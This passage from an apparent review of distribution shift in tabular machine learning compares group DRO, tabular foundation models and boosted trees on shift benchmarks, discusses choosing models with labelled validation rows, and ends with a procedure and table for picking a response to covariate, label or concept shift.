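The median then rose to 56%. A second version uses several subsets of the training table as contexts to get several estimates of the labelling rule. It trains for the worst mixture of these estimates combined with small changes to the features. This allows the rule to change, but only to a mixture of those estimates.

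On five standard tables, the first version raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6% and mean group accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. Fine-tuning the same component with the ordinary loss left worst-group accuracy at 47.3%, so the gain came from the group DRO objective. It isn't clear how much of the gain requires the attention mechanism. Each evaluation group combines an attribute, such as sex, with the class, so balancing the two class errors alone would probably raise worst-group accuracy. McDowell and colleagues got a similar gain on the worse class, on other tables, by changing only the decision threshold.

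The results were mixed on income data from Arizona (AZ), Massachusetts (MA) and Michigan (MI). The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Training to test | TabPFN-3 | Clustered groups | Mixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZ to AZ | 59.9% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| MI to MI | 63.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| MA to MA | 77.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| AZ to MA | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| MA to MI | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
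| MI to AZ | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Performance on the worst-performing group fell in both cases where the model learned from Massachusetts data. The unadapted model already performed much more evenly across groups in those cases, so the adaptation may have corrected for an imbalance that hardly existed. Kim and colleagues emphasise the improved averages, but anyone adapting a model for a single state needs to check the results for that state.

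### The case for the robust methods

A method's failure on a benchmark doesn't contradict its guarantee if the shift is outside the set it was built to withstand. Group DRO covers new mixtures of known groups, but TableShift tests it on groups that are absent from training. DRO over features covers covariate shift, but most of the large losses in WhyShift came from changes in the labelling rule.

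Both collections applied DRO to ordinary neural networks and compared it with boosted trees, so part of DRO's deficit comes from the network. But DRO had no consistent advantage over an ordinary network either. In TableShift, it gained 1.7 points of test accuracy on College Scorecard and 0.4 on food stamps, tied on diabetes, and lost 10.7 on HELOC, where it behaved like a constant classifier. Liu and colleagues used XGBoost as the base for methods that correct imbalance or unfairness, and found no clear improvement over XGBoost alone. In an exploratory test, Gardner and colleagues combined robust losses with stronger networks, which didn't change their conclusions.

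The third complaint is that both studies tuned for accuracy on the training distribution, which favours the settings that give up the least accuracy for robustness. This can completely defeat the objective. On HELOC, the version of class-based group DRO selected this way had the same accuracy as a constant classifier, which gets every row of one class wrong. The method is meant to prevent that outcome.

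I find the first objection the most convincing, and the foundation-model experiment supports it.

The experiment used the same groups for training and testing and measured performance on the worst one. The training objective had a large effect on that performance, but the developer still needs to know which shift to expect.

### What labelled validation rows add

A developer with a few labelled test rows can use them to choose between models. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing settings for the shift from California to Puerto Rico. Three used only Californian rows and judged settings by average accuracy, the difference in accuracy between subgroups, or accuracy on the worst subgroup. These three gave similar results. The fourth used accuracy on Puerto Rican rows, which clearly improved DRO and tree ensembles but did little for the imbalance methods.

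The choice of validation rows matters more as training tables grow. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on eight tables with 10,000 to about ten million rows. When they tuned neural networks and chose when to stop training using rows from the training distribution, adding data beyond about a million rows improved performance on that distribution but worsened it on shifted rows in several tables. LightGBM had the same problem, but less severely. When the validation rows were closer to the test distribution, such as rows from a later period, performance under shift generally stayed stable or improved as they added data.

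Foundation models have no built-in use for a separate validation set, so users commonly add its rows to the context. Rubachev and colleagues found that this helped but did not stop performance from declining as the rest of the context grew. A few relevant rows among millions of older ones probably have limited influence.

Their validation sets were large, and a small one is much less reliable for choosing between models. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of the test rows and one is five points more accurate. Choosing by accuracy on 32 validation rows picks the better model about four times in five, while using 250 rows does so more than 99% of the time. With hundreds of candidates, the model that scores best on 32 rows will often just be lucky, so it makes sense to compare only a few. Some of the labelled rows may also be more useful for training than for validation, as Zeng and colleagues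 found when they split 64 rows between the two.

### Choosing a response

A reasonable procedure starts with a strong ordinary model, because none of the robust methods has reliably beaten one:

1. Tune boosted trees and a tabular foundation model, and score both on a natural split, such as a later year or an unseen hospital.
2. Use knowledge of how the data arise, and any test rows, to decide which shift is most likely. With enough labelled test rows, the decomposition by Cai and colleagues can help.
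3. Choose a response from the table below.
4. Compare it with the ordinary version of the same model, with equal effort spent on tuning. Keep it only if it does better on the score that matters in use, on rows that resemble the test distribution.

| Likely shift | Training rows only | Plus unlabelled test rows | Plus labelled test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Use a flexible model. Try group DRO if known groups may become more common. | Check the overlap. Weight the training rows if the model is misspecified. | Choose the model on them, and label more rows where training data are scarce. |
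| Label | Calibrate the model. Balance the class errors if the frequencies could change a lot. | Estimate the new frequencies and correct the probabilities. | Count the classes in a random sample, and check that the features within each class have stayed the same. |
| Concept | Record likely missing variables. Try an invariance method if several domains show the same kind of change. | Look for a feature that the class affects in a stable way. Otherwise, get labels. | Fine-tune or retrain, and collect more labels where the rule changed. |
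| Unknown | Keep the ordinary model and plan to collect labels. | Find out which columns changed, then label a small random sample. | Measure the loss first, then diagnose it. |
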